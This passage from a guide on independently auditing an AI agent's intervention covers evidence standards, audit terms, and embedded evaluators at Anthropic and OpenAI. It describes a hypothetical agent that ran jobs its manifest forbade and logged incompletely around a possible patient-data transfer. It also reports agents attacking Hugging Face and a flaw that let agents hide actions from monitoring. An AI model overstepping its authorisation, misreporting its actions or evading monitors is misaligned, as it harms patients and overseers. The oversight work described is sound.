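| Claim | Evidence | Main objection | Remaining doubt | Result |
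|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did only what the manifest allowed | Job lists show a forbidden job on 12 computers, and login records link it to the agent's account | Somebody else may have used the account | Slight, because the job appeared only on computers the agent had patched | False |
| The agent took no patient data | The agent's log shows no such action | The log also omits the 22:09 transfer, and nobody can read the file that appeared a minute later | Large | Undecided |
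| The intervention had ended by 04:00 | The 12 jobs were still waiting | None of them ever ran | None, if the parties agreed that a waiting job counts | False |
| The agent has been inactive for 30 days | The recorders captured no login or connection, and the old credentials fail | A remnant may make contact rarely or wait for a trigger | A remnant that calls once a month on average has a 37% chance of staying silent | No activity found |
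| The agent left only the agreed changes | The search found the 12 jobs and an empty folder | The folder is harmless | None, because the agreed list does not include either | False |
| Fewer than 1% of the computers hold another remnant | A deep search of 498 random computers found none | The search misses some remnants | Rare remnants, and kinds that the search can't detect | None found |

The second row matters most to patients. In this case, the auditor can look next at the text that the model received at about 22:09, which the company should have. If another firm runs the model, that firm's usage records may show how much text arrived in that minute, and a sudden jump would suggest that the model had read the data. Those records rank higher than the company's own.

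### Terms to agree before the run

Both parties should sign the terms of the audit when they sign the manifest, because afterwards whichever party has more to hide will want to narrow the terms.

The auditor must be able to choose what to examine and to widen the search. If the company could exclude the update server, the audit might miss the machine where a backdoor would do the most harm. The auditor also needs the original records, because someone has already chosen what to include in a summary, and needs permission to run tests, such as checking whether old credentials still work. Medical staff can postpone a test that might endanger a patient, but if they never allow it, the auditor should state in the report that it wasn't run.

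Interviews can reveal events missing from the logs, such as a technician switching off a recorder to speed up a slow computer. The auditor should decide whom to interview and speak to them without a manager in the room.

The parties should agree a fixed fee and deposit it with a third party before 22:00, so that neither can withhold it over an unwelcome finding. An auditor who hopes for more work from the company still has a reason to be lenient, so the report should disclose any other business between them.

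The auditor should also control the text of the audit report. The parties have perhaps 14 days to submit written corrections of factual errors and to ask for the removal of patient data, passwords and details that would help an attacker. The auditor marks each removal and states whether it weakens a conclusion.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, September 2026), an open letter, sets out similar terms for outsiders who work inside AI companies. Its more than 100 signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They ask for evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, and for there to be several evaluating organisations that can publish their disagreements. They also want evaluators protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. The hospital's terms could easily omit this protection, but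 without it a small auditing firm might soften a finding if a large company threatened to sue.

### Evidence and testimony that a court can use

Investigators who follow ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline on collecting digital evidence, document and justify each step so that someone else can check it. Ideally, a second examiner who follows the same steps gets the same result. This is possible when copying a disk, but a running computer's memory changes constantly, so investigators have to explain why they copied it and what the copying may have altered. They also keep a chain of custody, a record of who held each item, when, and for what purpose. Under Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that a digital copy is exact, usually by its hash, instead of testifying to it, but the certificate does not show that the original's contents are true.

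If the auditor testifies as an expert in a US federal court, Rule 702 requires the side that calls the auditor to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The committee that amended the rule in 2023 advised judges to obtain, where possible, an estimate of a forensic method's error rate. It also warned forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective and could be wrong. An auditor who has measured the search's detection rate with planted canaries can supply such an estimate, and may satisfy the rule more easily than one who can offer only long experience.

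### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues met some of these terms. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how far the intruders got into the systems, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The results are therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but they can't support a claim that OpenAI removed everything the agents left.

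Access to records improved during the work. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July, but invited the investigators back on 5–6 and 15–16 August after they raised questions about how it assembled the data and pointed out gaps. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could not run tests on the main model, the unreleased one behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. They could read what the model had done but could not put it in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same again. Such access is possible in principle. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

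METR and Redwood took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's model for analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed some structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. An auditor can reasonably accept corrections of fact, but changes of emphasis are riskier because readers can't see what the earlier version stressed.

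These terms were still better than those of an earlier review. METR (2025) was under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post about OpenAI's testing of an open-weight model to OpenAI for approval.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the investigation was incomplete because the investigators had little time and relied heavily on AI to read the records. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. In their defence, Wijk and colleagues, who had reported the AI's errors themselves, write that nobody could have examined so much material in the time without AI, that OpenAI answered their questions openly, and that bringing in outsiders while a company is still investigating is very valuable. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

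The criticism of the investigation's depth is fair, but the investigators did correct the public account of who had attacked Hugging Face and why, and they needed the transcripts to do it. The narrow scope seems the more serious limitation, because more days would not have helped with questions the investigators had agreed not to ask.

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, to test the system that monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. With access to internal code, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and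 Redwood could not decide on their own to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Wider access at Anthropic and OpenAI

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

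Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six evaluators' work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also stops the evaluators from asking those colleagues to check a doubtful conclusion.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what a company understands about its systems and what outsiders understand. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, doesn't get the same terms as METR. It is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

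The main objection to the METR agreement is that the team is too small. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people can still find important faults, but they can't establish that there are no others. METR reports that in an earlier exercise, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

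OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The first three evaluate AI models for risks. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

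*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces many of the terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's own agreement. The table compares two of these agreements with the earlier inquiry and with METR's access at Anthropic.

| Term | Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
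|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Three people, six days | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Seven questions about one incident | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Unreleased models | No use of the main one | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected ones | At least one |
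| Staff | Nine researchers | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff | Pre-approved researchers |
| Limits on publishing | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results about models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of information that interviews are meant to uncover. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports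 that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem privately would probably stay silent.

In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The thezvi post welcomes the work but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. It also quotes three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, who argue the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

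Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", the standard OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected its conclusions. The hospital's auditor should keep the same kind of list so that readers can judge how much a missing record matters.

Neither of these OpenAI assessments could have produced results by the start of December, because Transluce's staff were not due to begin until that month and Apollo's work will take four months.

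More audits should follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro reports that OpenAI agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. There are still no common standards for such assessments, so an auditor who signs a contract now should insist on a right to widen the scope once they exist.

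### When the evidence is secret

An auditor has to show enough evidence for others to check the verdict, but disclosing some of it can do harm. The agent's exact commands might help an attacker enter another hospital, and its log may contain patient data. According to CNA's October reports, AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, yet the information an assessor needs to judge a risk can be a company's most valuable.

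One remedy is to let reviewers with a government security clearance see everything and publish only their conclusions. This works better when a private company ran the intervention than when a government did, because that government may also have chosen the reviewers.

A sealed deposit keeps the full report available for a later dispute. The auditor hashes each paragraph together with a random number, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes, and publishes the root with the redacted version. If a court orders the release of a paragraph five years later, anyone can check that it is the original text. The full report should also go to someone who can act on it now. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI foundation's board.

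The third remedy is for two rival teams, one chosen by the hospital and one by the security company, to examine the same secret evidence and publish a list of the points on which they agree and disagree. English civil courts can order opposing experts to prepare such a list. A reader who can't see the evidence learns a good deal when two teams with opposite reasons to find fault agree. Their agreement doesn't help if both teams depend on the same incomplete log.

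Japan's 2025 law on active cyber defence lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces enter and disable computers that attackers are using. The law also created a permanent, independent commission to oversee these operations, with a chair and four members whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The police and the Self-Defense Forces normally need the commission's approval before they act. In an emergency they can act first and notify the commission afterwards, and it can then make recommendations. The commission also reports to parliament every year.

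A standing commission can read secret plans without negotiating access each time, and the operator can't choose a more lenient reviewer for a difficult case. Such a commission would be a good model for approving an action manifest, but approval beforehand is evidence only of the plan, like an FBI affidavit. To judge the result as well, the commission would need the raw logs, its own technical staff and the power to test the machines afterwards.

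### Wording the verdict

The international standard ISAE 3000, which covers assurance work other than audits of past accounts, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives an opinion that the claim is correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything suggested that the claim is materially wrong. The standard doesn't set a percentage for either level, so the hospital's auditor should also report the calculated figures.

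The auditor can give reasonable assurance that the log store received a login at 23:17, and perhaps that a disabled password no longer works. The evidence usually allows at most limited assurance that the network was quiet for a month. No amount of work would justify either level of assurance that the agent left nothing anywhere.

The verdicts for the hospital might read as follows.

- **Scope:** The agent created a scheduled job on 12 computers, which the manifest did not allow. The claim that it acted only as described is false. The auditor could not determine whether it also copied patient data to computer 2260 at 22:09, and has found no innocent explanation for that transfer.
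- **Stop:** The intervention had not ended by 04:00, because the 12 jobs were still waiting to run. In the 30 days after the hospital removed them, the listed recorders captured no activity by the agent. They could easily have missed a remnant that makes contact only once a month.
- **Remnants:** The agent left the 12 jobs and an empty folder, neither of which was on the agreed list. A deep search of 498 randomly chosen computers found nothing else. If at least 1% of the hospital's computers had held another remnant of the kinds tested, the search would have had about a 95% chance of finding one. The auditor gives no opinion on other kinds of remnant or on copies stored outside the hospital.

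The auditor should avoid the phrases "the network is clean" and "fully resolved", because nobody could test them. "No evidence of further access" is acceptable only next to a description of the search, because it would also be true if nobody had searched.

Sometimes the auditor should refuse to give a favourable verdict at all, even a limited one. A proven breach still belongs in the report, since a forbidden job refutes the scope claim however poor the other records are. Any of these findings should rule out a favourable verdict on the claims it affects:

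- The log does not match the roots that outside witnesses stored during the run.
- The agent could change the only record of its actions.
- The program that ran has a different hash from the one the auditor inspected, and nobody can explain why.
- Somebody wiped the relevant machines before the investigators had copied them.
- The operator or the system owner withholds a record that could refute the claim.
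- A redaction removes evidence that a conclusion depends on, and the terms forbid the auditor to mention it.
- The auditor's fee or future work depends on the result.
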